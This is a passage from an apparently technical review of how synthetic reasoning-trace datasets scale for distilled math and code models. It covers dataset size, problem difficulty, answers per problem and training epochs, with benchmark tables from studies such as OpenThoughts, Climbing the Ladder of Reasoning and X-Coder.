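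The GPQA Diamond results are harder to interpret. The student gained less than a point per doubling of the data and remained 11 points behind its teacher, but only a twelfth of the data was science. The benchmark also has only 198 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the curve could be flat or still rising.

If the AIME 2025 score kept rising 3.4 points with each doubling of the data, the student would catch up with its teacher, QwQ, at about 8 million examples. Guha's team don't know whether such curves stop at the teacher's level. They did find that a student could beat its teacher at classifying Supreme Court opinions as liberal or conservative. They had R1 analyze each of 2,000 opinions five times and kept the traces that agreed with its majority answer. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on those traces was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 73.9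 percent for R1. Majority voting had probably removed some of R1's mistakes.

The curves aren't smooth. Code scores dipped slightly at 100,000 examples, and repeating the training and testing didn't fully explain such irregularities. One possible cause is that the team changed the training settings with the size of the dataset:

| Examples | Epochs | Learning rate | Examples per update |
|---|---|---|---|
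| Under 1,000 | 13 | 0.00001 | 32 |
| 1,000 to 3,160 | 7 | 0.00002 | 96 |
| 3,160 to 31,600 | 5 | 0.00004 | 128 |
| Over 31,600 | 5 | 0.00008 | 512 |

With these settings, the student gets about 1,230 updates from 31,600 examples but at most about 980 from 100,000. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.) Tuning the settings for each dataset size is reasonable, since no single choice suits both 316 examples and a million, but it means the curve doesn't isolate the effect of data. The number of epochs can also matter a lot, as the title of *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests.

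### Four generations of the same model

OpenThoughts3 was the project's fourth dataset. All four students have 7 billion parameters:

| Student | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 |

More data explains little of the last increase in the AIME 2025 column. The dataset grew by only a fifth, which would add about one point at four points per doubling, but the score rose by 14.6. Nearly all of the gain must have come from the new recipe, which used a different teacher and better questions. A sample of 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 gave a score of 41.0, compared with 38.7 from the entire previous set.

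The recipe also changed in the earlier steps, so the table can't show how much of those gains came from quantity. It does show that a model of this size can score above 38.7, though a team that kept adding the earlier kind of data might have concluded that 38.7 was close to the limit.

Safety got worse as reasoning improved. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, GPT-4o rated 14.5 percent of the original Qwen model's answers as fully harmful. The rate was 36.8 percent for OpenThinker, 42.8 percent for OpenThinker2 and 55.5 percent for OpenThinker3, which had no safety examples in its training data.

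### Do harder tests flatten first?

In *CogAtom*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few other experiments to pass a million examples. They had GPT-4o solve 9,403 seed problems and list the ideas each solution needed, which gave about 44,000 "reasoning atoms". As in MathScale, a random walk then linked ideas that occurred together, but this one avoided the most common ideas to make the combinations less predictable. A model wrote a new problem from each combination of ten ideas, and a teacher solved it.

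A 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model was trained on growing amounts of this data. The table's last column shows the share of errors at 300,000 examples that had disappeared by 1.6 million.

| Benchmark | 300,000 | 500,000 | 1 million | 1.6 million | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 1.5 | 15% |
| MATH | 87.2 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 3.4 | 27% |
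| AMC | 59.4 | 65.5 | 70.1 | 64.2 | 4.8 | 12% |
| AIME | 27.0 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 33.0 | 6.0 | 8% |

AIME, the hardest test, gained the most points. Its gains per doubling of the data also held up, at 2.7, 2.0 and 2.9 points, while those on MATH fell from 3.0 to about 0.6. We would expect the opposite if hard tests flattened first. But GSM8K had less than ten points left to gain, and AIME improved the least when measured by the share of errors removed. The student model was still improving on AIME, though it had a long way to go.

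Even this is uncertain, because six points is less than two questions on a single year's AIME. Chen's team don't specify which AIME papers they used for this curve. They describe taking one deterministic answer per question, which on 30 questions can only give multiples of 3.3 points. Their scores don't fit that pattern, so they must have used a different number of questions or some kind of averaging.

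The AMC peak at a million examples could easily be noise too. In the team's other experiments, AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies that the test has 40 questions, so the drop from the peak is two or three questions. It would also be strange for more data to make the student worse at AMC while it improved at the harder AIME. In OpenThoughts, AMC scores were higher at 1.2 million examples than at 100,000.

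Chen and colleagues found a less regular pattern in physics. When they doubled the training set from 300,000 to 600,000 problems, scores rose on three tests and fell on two, including university physics, where they fell from 58.8 to 52.9 percent.

Scores on hard math tests also kept rising in two smaller experiments. *ScaleDiff* (2025) expanded an existing problem set with new difficult problems, adding between half and twice the set's original size. Scores on both AIME tests kept rising, but MATH500 scores didn't. *AgentMath* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept improving as its training set grew from 2,000 to 300,000 examples, with solutions that use software tools. But these AIME averages, like MATH scores, could hide a plateau on the hardest problems.

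Developers of newer open reasoning models don't always publish a data scaling curve. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports scores after each stage of training but not for different amounts of SFT data. Its 8-billion-parameter student, built on Qwen3 and trained largely on traces from a later version of R1, scored 72.8 on AIME 2025 after SFT alone. That is almost 20 points above OpenThinker3, which has only a billion fewer parameters. The two models differ in base model, teacher and data, so the gain can't be credited to any one of these, but it does show that the ceiling for models of about this size is well above the highest score on the OpenThoughts curve.

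## On which math problems does the curve flatten?

An average AIME score can keep rising even if the hardest questions stay unsolved. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split the 30 questions of AIME 2024 into four groups and measured how accuracy on each group changed with the amount of data. They report that accuracy on hard questions levels off at about 65 percent, and that more data does not improve accuracy on the hardest few.

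### Four groups of questions

Sun's team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for five epochs on 100 to 20,000 math traces by DeepSeek-R1, excluding traces with wrong final answers. Each resulting model attempted every question eight times.

The 30 questions are grouped by how well models did on them, not by the mathematics involved. Four are "easy", because Qwen solved them more than half the time before any fine-tuning. Ten are "medium", because models trained on about 1,000 traces solved them more than half the time. Twelve are "hard", and four are "extremely hard", with accuracy below 10 percent across the models compared. Teams outside the study trained the last three students in the table.

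| Training examples | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 78.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 59.6 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 62.9 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
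| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 100.0 | 95.0 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| 800,000 (DeepSeek's student) | 100.0 | 92.5 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| R1, the teacher | 100.0 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 | 78.8 |

A thousand traces were enough for students to solve most of the medium questions, and the subject of the traces hardly mattered. Students trained only on algebra, only on geometry or only on one of five other subjects all scored between 87 and 93 percent on them. The model that wrote the traces mattered much more. A student trained on Gemini's traces for the 1,000 questions from *s1* scored 58.8 percent on medium questions and 8.3 percent on hard ones, while a student trained on R1's traces for the same questions scored 91.3 and 31.3 percent.

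The medium result follows partly from the definition. Medium questions are those that models trained on about 1,000 traces can usually solve, so another such model would usually solve them too. The hard column is more informative because the definition doesn't determine how accuracy on hard questions grows from there.

The poor result at the start of the curve may be due to too little training as much as too little data. The student trained on 100 examples did worse than the original model, even on easy questions. With 32 examples per update, five epochs over 100 examples give only about 16 updates. That may be enough to disrupt the model's old way of answering but not enough to teach it a new one.

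The overall AIME score rose slowly, by 16 points, as the training set grew from 1,000 to 1 million examples. The twelve hard questions account for about 14.5 of those points. Scores on the easy and medium questions had little room to improve, and scores on the extremely hard ones didn't change.

### One weak step can spoil a long solution

Sun and colleagues explain the slower progress on hard questions by the number of steps in a solution. Like Li and Wang's team with grade-school problems, they treat the steps as independent and multiply their success rates, but here each step has its own rate:

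$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_i s_i$$

As a test, Sun's team broke one of the hard questions into four subquestions. It concerns a triangle inside a circle and asks for the length of a chord, which a solver can find by working out the coordinates of one point after another. The student trained on R1's traces for the *s1* questions answered the first two subquestions correctly every time, the third in seven of eight attempts and the fourth in three of eight:

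$$1.0 \times 1.0 \times 0.875 \times 0.375 = 0.33$$

It solved the full question in three of eight attempts, or 37.5 percent. For LIMO's student, the product was 19 percent and the measured accuracy was 12.5 percent. These figures agree about as well as one could expect, but eight attempts are a weak test, because an accuracy of one third measured over eight attempts has a standard error of about 17 percentage points.

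The effect is much stronger in longer solutions. A student that gets each step right 75 percent of the time solves a ten-step problem in 5.6 percent of attempts. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds in 35 percent. In the table below, each row halves the student's error per step.

| Success per step | Two-step problem | Ten-step problem |
|---|---|---|
| 75.0 | 56 | 6 |
| 87.5 | 77 | 26 |
| 93.8 | 88 | 52 |
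| 96.9 | 94 | 73 |
| 98.4 | 97 | 85 |

The ten-step column rises by about 21 points, then 26, 20 and 13. The gains shrink above 50 percent even though the student keeps halving its errors. The student may therefore still be learning at the same pace when its gains on a hard group of problems shrink above that level.

In both questions that Sun's team broke into subquestions, though, a single step causes most of the failures, rather than many unreliable steps adding up. A hard question about a tetrahedron requires a long calculation of its volume. The *s1* student got the volume right in two of eight attempts and the other two subquestions right every time. More practice with one kind of calculation might help such a student more than greater overall reliability.

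The steps aren't fully independent either. LIMO's student never found the volume when asked for it separately, yet it solved the whole tetrahedron question once in eight attempts, which should be impossible under the formula. It may have taken a different route or caught its own mistake, which training on long traces is supposed to teach.

As with Xwin-Math, extra data seems mostly to have made the students more reliable. Students trained on 2,000 to 1 million examples solved between 77 and 87 percent of the AIME questions at least once in eight attempts, with no clear trend, while their average accuracy rose from 60 to 72 percent. Sun and colleagues argue that a student trained on 1,000 examples can potentially solve as many questions as R1, but their comparison favors the student, which reached 90 percent with 32 attempts per question while R1 did so with eight.

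### The reported ceiling of 65 percent

The 65 percent figure is OpenThinker2's score of 64.6 on the hard questions. It is the last point on the curve, and Sun's team had no student trained on more data to show whether the score stays there. OpenThinker2 was also trained on another team's dataset, with different questions and training settings. DeepSeek's student scored only 50.0 with 800,000 examples. Going from 800,000 to 1 million examples is a third of a doubling, so most of the 14.6-point gap between the two students must have another cause.

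The curve looks flat between 5,000 and 114,000 examples, with accuracy on hard questions at 47.9 percent for both. Those results alone would suggest a ceiling near 50 percent, but OpenThinker2 later exceeded that by almost 15 points.

No single logarithmic curve fits the growth, although Sun's team describe it as logarithmic. The hard group gained about 11 points per doubling from 500 to 5,000 examples, but only about 2 from 5,000 to 1 million. This bend is too large to be noise, but much of the finer detail could be. Twelve questions with eight attempts each make 96 attempts, so the drop from 52.1 to 49.0 between 10,000 and 20,000 examples is a difference of three correct answers. If the questions vary in difficulty as in Miller's worked example, random variation between attempts alone gives the difference between two such scores a standard error of about 6 points. The flat stretch is then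 compatible with a true gain of up to about 2.5 points per doubling, but not with 11.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on AIME 2025, with 50 to 20,000 traces. Before fine-tuning, Qwen solved only one of these questions more than half the time, so they dropped the easy group and counted that question as medium. With a thousand traces in any subject, accuracy on medium questions was again nearly perfect, and accuracy on hard ones again rose roughly logarithmically. The repeat makes it less likely that the general pattern is peculiar to one exam, but it can't confirm the ceiling, because OpenThinker2 was the only model in this comparison trained with SFT on more than 20,000 examples.

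Later student models of the same size have scored above 65 percent. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three teacher models to the same 1.89 million requests, kept only those that passed an automatic check, and trained Qwen2.5-32B separately on each teacher's answers.

| Teacher | Student's AIME 2024 score | Student's AIME 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
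| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 79.4 | 62.2 |
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 84.3 | 72.2 |

With R1 as the teacher, the student scored about the same as OpenThinker2, although it had almost twice as many examples, only about 30 percent of them math. This suggests that R1's students level off at around 71 percent of the whole paper. The same base model and requests produced much higher scores with the other teachers.

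Tian and colleagues don't split their results by difficulty, but judging from the totals, the best of the three students probably scored above 65 percent on the hard group. Even if it solved every easy and medium question, a score of 65 percent on the hard group would require 87 percent on the extremely hard one, which is hardly believable. Its teacher, AM-Thinking-v1, has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1, so the better results didn't require a larger teacher.

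The calculation is even clearer for the Qwen2.5-32B-based model in NVIDIA's *OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B*, a July 2025 model card that covers four sizes. NVIDIA trained these models only with SFT, on 5 million answers by a newer version of R1. The 32B model scored 89.2 on AIME 2024. Even if it got all 18 questions outside the hard group right every time, it must have solved at least 73 percent of the hard ones. The AIME 2024 questions had been public for more than a year by then, so some may have been in the training data of the student or the teacher. But the model also scored 84.0 on the newer AIME 2025, far above any of Tian's students.

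The 65 percent ceiling therefore applies at most to models trained on the original R1's outputs, not to hard questions, SFT or 32-billion-parameter models in general.

### Questions that the teacher can't solve

The evidence for a flat curve is strongest on the hardest problems. In Sun's comparison, the seven student models trained on 2,000 or more examples made 224 attempts at the extremely hard questions, and none succeeded. The 0.8 percent accuracy at 1,000 examples represents one correct answer in 128 attempts.

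R1 itself solved these questions in only three of 32 attempts. Sun's team treat its ability as an upper limit for the students, since nearly all of them learned from its traces. Their filter probably lowered that limit further, since discarding wrong answers tends to discard the hardest problems, as it did in Skywork-Math. (For hard problems, *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports that a mixture of correct and incorrect traces gave a score on AIME 2024 1.66 points higher than correct traces alone, though a difference that small could be chance.)

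To find out what was missing, Sun and colleagues gave R1 hints and easier versions of three of the four questions. In one of these questions, roughly, each corner of a regular octagon is colored red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation takes every blue corner to a position that was red. The simple approach is to count by the number of blue corners. A suitable rotation always exists when there are three or fewer, which covers 93 of the 256 colorings, and never exists when there are five or more. Only the case of four blue corners needs careful counting, and it adds another 22.

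R1 instead organized the count by rotation, which produces many overlapping cases, and gave a wrong answer. Advising it to avoid overlapping cases didn't help, but telling it directly to go through the arrangements of blue corners did. When Sun's team asked separately about four blue corners, R1 correctly counted 22, so it could do the counting but didn't find the right way to divide the problem.

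R1 at one stage reached 384, one short of the correct answer, on a question about how many points two complicated curves cross at, but then rejected the number as impossibly large. The third question is how many rectangles the sides and diagonals of a regular 12-sided figure can form. Rotational symmetry cuts the work to a third, but R1 never used it, even after explicit hints about the symmetry. The original question comes with a diagram, and R1 accepts only text.

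In the product formula, finding the right approach is a step with a success rate close to zero. This keeps the product close to zero however reliable the other steps become, so more examples of ordinary problem-solving won't help. Examples of the missing approach might help, but the training data for a student of R1 would seldom include any. When GPT-4o-mini compared solutions to medium questions, it rated about half of the students' solutions as almost identical in strategy to R1's and the rest as mostly similar, whichever subject the student had trained on. This is modest evidence that students learn their teacher's strategies, because medium questions may have only one natural solution.

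Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found something similar with a smaller model and easier problems. They sampled 256 answers to each MATH500 question from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen math model and grouped the questions by how often the model was right. They then trained it on a teacher's solutions, using only problems it could already solve at least occasionally. Accuracy improved on the easier questions and fell on the hardest. DeepSeek's small student, trained on about 800,000 of R1's answers, improved even on the hardest questions, including some that the original model had never solved.

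Kim and colleagues conclude that a student learns a way of reasoning from traces limited to familiar problems, but needs new knowledge to solve new problems. This explanation is unproven because the two training sets also differed in other ways, including the number of examples. But it fits the pattern on AIME, where a student can learn the style that medium questions require from a few traces, and further progress depends on what else the data contain.

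*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up led by the same first author, tested unfamiliar approaches under more controlled conditions. It uses programs to generate math problems of 40 types at adjustable levels of complexity. For one type, a model trains on counting rectangles in an octagon and is tested on the 12-sided figure from the AIME question. Training made Qwen models better at more complex versions of familiar problems. It helped much less when a problem combined two skills the model had learned separately, and hardly at all when a problem required a new method. These models learned through RL, so the results are only indirect evidence about synthetic traces.

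By mid-2025, a model trained with SFT could solve even some of the extremely hard questions. NVIDIA's 32-billion-parameter model answered 28 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions correctly when scored on its most common answer from 64 attempts. Only 26 questions are outside the extremely hard group, so the model must have solved at least two of the four in it. Its teacher was a newer version of R1, and the model could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. If leaked questions don't explain the result, the earlier scores of zero were due more to the traces available at the time than to any limit of SFT.

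### Hand-picked examples against more examples

Sun's team also tested whether careful selection could replace quantity on the hard questions. For each of the twelve, they searched R1's traces for the 90 most similar problems, which gave about 1,000 examples. The student trained on these scored 33.6 percent on the hard group, compared with 28.4 percent for one trained on 1,000 random examples. Doubling the random set to 2,000 raised the score to 38.5 percent. (The paper's text puts that gain at 7 points, but its results give 10.) The larger random set gave the higher score even though the selection used the test questions, which a developer could not legitimately do.

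Selection still had an effect, since choosing the problems *least* like the test lowered the hard score to 20.3. The subject of the training problems also mattered more for the hard group than for the medium one, with hard scores ranging from 18.0 after training only on calculus to 37.2 after training only on geometry. With so few questions, geometry's lead may just reflect how much geometry this exam contained.

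The benefit of selecting examples also depends on the size of the training set. At around 1,000 examples, hand-picking helped about as much as half a doubling of the data. Between 5,000 and 114,000 examples, four and a half doublings added nothing measurable, so a five-point gain from better examples would have been larger than the gain from all the added data.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) used much larger sets of R1's traces to compare selection and scale in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. They called a problem easy if a small reasoning model solved it in all four attempts and hard if it solved it at most once. The scores below are averages over six math benchmarks after SFT.

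| Training set | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 selected (*s1*) | 74.1 | 24.2 |
| 102,000 easy | 74.8 | 52.4 |
| 102,000 random | 75.7 | 53.6 |
| 102,000 hard | 76.9 | 55.6 |
| 889,000 | 77.7 | 67.7 |

The Llama model gained about 4.5 points each time the number of examples doubled, both from 1,000 to 102,000 and from 102,000 to 889,000. Training it on hard problems instead of random ones added 2 points. For Qwen, hard problems added 1.2 points, more than half the gain from increasing 102,000 random examples to the full set.

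Qwen's scores look almost flat on a test made up mostly of easy problems. Of its 2,157 questions, 1,317 come from GSM8K and only 50 from AIME, so a model could improve a great deal on AIME and barely move the average. Ding and colleagues also cut off responses at 8,192 tokens, which is shorter than the average trace in their hard training set, so some responses to difficult problems probably never reached a final answer.

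*ScaleDiff* shows how selecting training examples affects scores on harder tests. The team sorted 558,000 examples using a model trained to skip long reasoning on simple problems, and counted a problem as difficult if the model reasoned at length. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model on different subsets. The last column averages these three tests with MATH500 and another competition.

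| Training set | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192,000 simple | 40.7 | 33.7 | 24.0 | 45.1 |
| 366,000 simple | 43.7 | 38.7 | 27.0 | 48.9 |
| 192,000 random | 54.3 | 42.0 | 31.3 | 53.3 |
| 192,000 difficult | 62.3 | 44.3 | 36.0 | 56.6 |
| All 558,000 | 63.0 | 51.7 | 33.3 | 59.2 |

On AIME 2024, a student trained on the difficult third of the data scored almost as high as one trained on the whole set, but on AIME 2025 it scored more than seven points lower. Averaged over the five tests, choosing difficult problems instead of random ones added 3.3 points, slightly less than doubling the random data would add (3.8). Nearly doubling the number of simple problems still left the student well below one trained on half as many difficult problems.

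### The best difficulty changes with the amount of data

The hardest problems available aren't always the best choice, although these results seem to favor them. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied difficulty and quantity together, measuring difficulty by the length of the reference solution. They trained Qwen math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on separate bands of difficulty and averaged their scores on MATH500, AIME 2024 and a third math test.

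Within each band, scores rose with more data and then flattened, sooner for easy problems. For any fixed number of examples, a middle level of difficulty worked best, and the best level rose as the number grew. In a separate test on R1's OpenR1-Math traces, which Sun's team had also used, removing the longest tenth of the examples helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large. Removing the shortest tenth helped only in large sets.

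To find out why, Liu and colleagues generated word problems that required between 2 and 20 arithmetic operations, which let them set the difficulty exactly and test each level separately. A model trained on easy problems got better at easy ones and worse at harder ones. When there were few examples, training on very hard problems lowered accuracy at every level, because the model hadn't seen enough of them to learn a method that carried over to new problems. With more examples, hard problems began to raise accuracy on hard test questions, while easy ones added little.

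They describe this as a trade-off between two gaps. The generalization gap is the loss from having too few examples to master the training problems, and it is largest when those problems are hard. The extrapolation gap is the loss from being tested on harder problems than those in the training set, and it is largest when the training problems are easy. More data greatly shrinks the first gap, but does little to shrink the second if all the training problems are too easy.

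Accuracy on hard questions can therefore level off as a training set with a fixed mix of problems grows, even if harder training problems would still raise it. Sun's team used the same kind of random mix from 100 to 20,000 examples, which may partly explain why their scores on hard questions stalled near 50 percent. This remains a guess, since the flat stretch included two other teams' datasets and Liu's models were much smaller.

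A model may also need more than one worked solution to learn some hard problems. *CoScale-RL* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 90 problems and gradually increased the number of solutions to each. The model learned to solve some of the harder ones only after it had seen several different solutions. Adding new problems instead improved its results more broadly, but more slowly.

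## Is it better to add new problems, more answers per problem or more passes over the data?

A million training examples can be a million problems with one answer each, or about 60,000 problems with 16 answers each, which is close to how OpenThoughts3 built its math data. A developer can also train the student model on the same examples several times, which requires no new data. Performance may level off because the number of problems, answers per problem or passes has reached its limit, yet still improve if the developer increases one of the others.

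Extra passes complicate nearly every data scaling curve. A model's weights change once per batch, a group of examples that it processes together, so

$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

If a team doubles the examples and keeps the epochs and batch size the same, the student model also gets twice as many updates. Its score may rise because of the new examples or just because it trained for longer.

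### AceReason-Nemotron's seven datasets

Liu and colleagues compared adding prompts with adding responses per prompt while developing *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven sets of R1's traces, from 36,000 examples to 2.2 million, and continued each run until accuracy stopped improving. Each set is roughly half math and half code. The four smallest sets have one response per prompt. The larger sets have more prompts and more responses to each, and the largest has 383,000 prompts with an average of almost six responses each.

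The team then fitted a formula to the seven results:

$$z = a \log_2 x + b \log_2 y + c$$

Here *x* is the number of unique prompts, *y* is the number of responses per prompt, and *z* is the average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two versions of LiveCodeBench. The best fit had *a* = 4.83 and *b* = 2.64, and it accounted for 98.9 percent of the variation in accuracy (R-squared = 0.989). Liu's team concluded that new prompts probably help more than extra responses, and recommended adding responses once new prompts become hard to find.

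The high R-squared is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks. The formula has three constants fitted to only seven points, and accuracy rose steadily with dataset size, so many other increasing formulas would fit almost as well.

The number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt also grew together, so it is hard to tell which raised the score. Liu's team added prompts first and responses later, so if gains were slowing for some other reason, the fit would attribute the slowdown to the responses.

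Before fitting, the team rescaled both logarithms to have a standard deviation of one, so each coefficient is the gain in points from one standard deviation, not from one doubling. That gain is 4.83 for the logarithm of prompts and 2.64 for the logarithm of responses per prompt. From the smallest set to the largest, the number of prompts doubled 3.4 times and the number of responses per prompt doubled 2.5 times. If the standard deviations are in the same proportion, doubling the prompts raises the score by about 1.4 times as much as doubling the responses, not by 1.8 times, which is the ratio of the coefficients.

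The cleanest comparison in the experiment favors extra responses. The last two sets have similar numbers of prompts, but the larger one has nearly twice as many responses per prompt, and the AIME 2025 score rose from 41.3 to 49.3. Between the third and fourth sets, the team added 16,000 math problems with one response each, and scores rose by 2 points on AIME 2025 and 4 on AIME 2024. The addition less than doubled the number of math problems, since even the smallest set had 18,000, but the result hardly suggests that adding prompts is always better.

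### New problems or new answers, with the total fixed

A more direct test keeps the number of examples constant. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on competitive programming, using tasks that models wrote from combinations of algorithmic concepts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for eight epochs on each of three sets of 64,000 examples. It scored highest on LiveCodeBench with 64,000 tasks and one solution each, lower with 16,000 tasks and four solutions each, and lowest with 8,000 tasks and eight solutions each. All three runs used the same batch size, so they had the same number of updates.

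A larger pair of sets, each with 200,000 examples, gives a sense of how much this matters:

| Training set | LiveCodeBench average | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tasks, 8 solutions each | 52.5 | 82.0 | 67.4 | 27.7 |
| 200,000 tasks, 1 solution each | 60.3 | 96.8 | 73.3 | 37.8 |

Using eight times as many tasks raised the score by 7.8 points, and by about ten points on hard problems. Wu's team attributes this to broader coverage of algorithms.

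Increasing the number of tasks, with one solution for each, raised the score from 43.7 with 32,000 tasks to 62.7 with 200,000. Training on a different set of 32,000 tasks gave 35.9, and the final model, trained on 200,000, scored 60.3. Depending on which scores are compared, each doubling of the number of tasks added about 6 to 10 points. Even 6 points per doubling is a steep gain for a dataset of this size.

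Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran a similar test in math and found almost no difference. They drew between 500 and 16,000 problems from an existing collection and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write 64,000 solutions in every case, from 128 attempts at each of 500 problems to four attempts at each of 16,000. They then trained four base models on the correct solutions, and average scores over five math benchmarks were about the same whichever mixture a model trained on. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result for just 50 examples, where ten problems with five solutions each did about as well as 50 problems with one.

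Yu and colleagues argue that long solutions mainly teach a student to organize what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step reasoning. A few hundred problems could be enough to demonstrate this kind of reasoning. In support, they found that students improved even when trained only on problems they could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts.

An experiment with a toy game suggests that about half of the gain from training on long reasoning traces doesn't depend on the content of the problems. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on long traces about this one game, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7 to 41.7. Training on traces about real math problems instead raised it to 66.0, so the game produced a little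 over half of that gain. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it produced about 40 percent.

This could reconcile *X-Coder* with the math results. Contest programming calls for many specific algorithms, and a student model may need different tasks to learn when each one applies. The teacher in Yu's experiment was also a small model with its long reasoning mode turned off, so its solutions may have taught little beyond a way of working, no matter how many problems they covered. The average over five benchmarks could also hide a difference on AIME, the hardest of them.

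OpenMathInstruct-2 found a large benefit from more unique questions, while OpenThoughts found a small one in math and little in science and code. These results don't settle the question, but across these experiments new problems did at least roughly as well as new answers for the same total number of examples, and sometimes much better. The best argument for new answers is that they are easier to get.

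How much an extra answer adds may depend on which teacher writes it. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared training on twelve solutions per problem from twelve teachers with training on twelve from a single teacher. After reinforcement learning, a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on the twelve teachers' solutions solved a wider range of puzzles and did better on math than one trained on the single teacher's.

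### Thirty-two passes over 1,600 examples

Repeating the same text requires no new data, but pretraining experience suggests that it soon stops helping. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes a rule of thumb of about four epochs for web text, but notes that Microsoft's Phi-4 gained from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data.

For long reasoning traces, much more repetition can help. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues trained each student model for 51,200 updates, with one example per update. These updates covered either one pass over 51,200 examples or more passes over fewer examples. The traces came from a public collection that covers math, code, instruction-following and conversation.

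The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. "Tokens recalled" is the share of tokens in the training traces that Olmo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, predicted correctly after training.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Tokens recalled | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 75.7% | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 78.8% | 18.9 | 16.2 |
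| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 84.1% | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 92.2% | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 98.0% | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 100% | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 | 100% | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 100% | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo scored more than twice as high after 32 passes over 1,600 examples as after one pass over 51,200. The gap of almost 22 points is far too large to be noise. Learning-rate tuning doesn't explain it either, because every run used the rate that worked best for the single pass.

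The gains ended at about the point when the students had memorized their training traces. Memorization depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on the number of examples, so Kopiczko and colleagues suggest adding epochs until the student recalls nearly every token. Stopping when the prediction error on unseen traces began to rise, the usual sign of overfitting, would have ended training much too early.

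Going past that point didn't hurt Olmo, but it did hurt the Qwen models. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model memorized fastest, peaked at eight epochs and then lost more than half of its score. Having too few examples may explain part of this decline, since the number of examples falls as the number of epochs rises.

### Unfinished answers

Much of the difference comes from whether the student finishes its answers. Across the three benchmarks, Olmo ended only 24 percent of its answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens after one epoch, and 89 percent after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer counts as wrong. A separate breakdown for GPQA shows how much this matters:

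| Epochs | Examples | Answers finished | Correct, of finished answers | Correct, of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

Overall accuracy, in the last column, is the share of answers finished multiplied by the accuracy among finished answers. It tripled from the first row to the last, while accuracy among finished answers hardly changed. The table therefore gives little evidence that the later students reason better on GPQA. They still could, because a student may finish easier questions more often, which would raise the first row's accuracy among finished answers.

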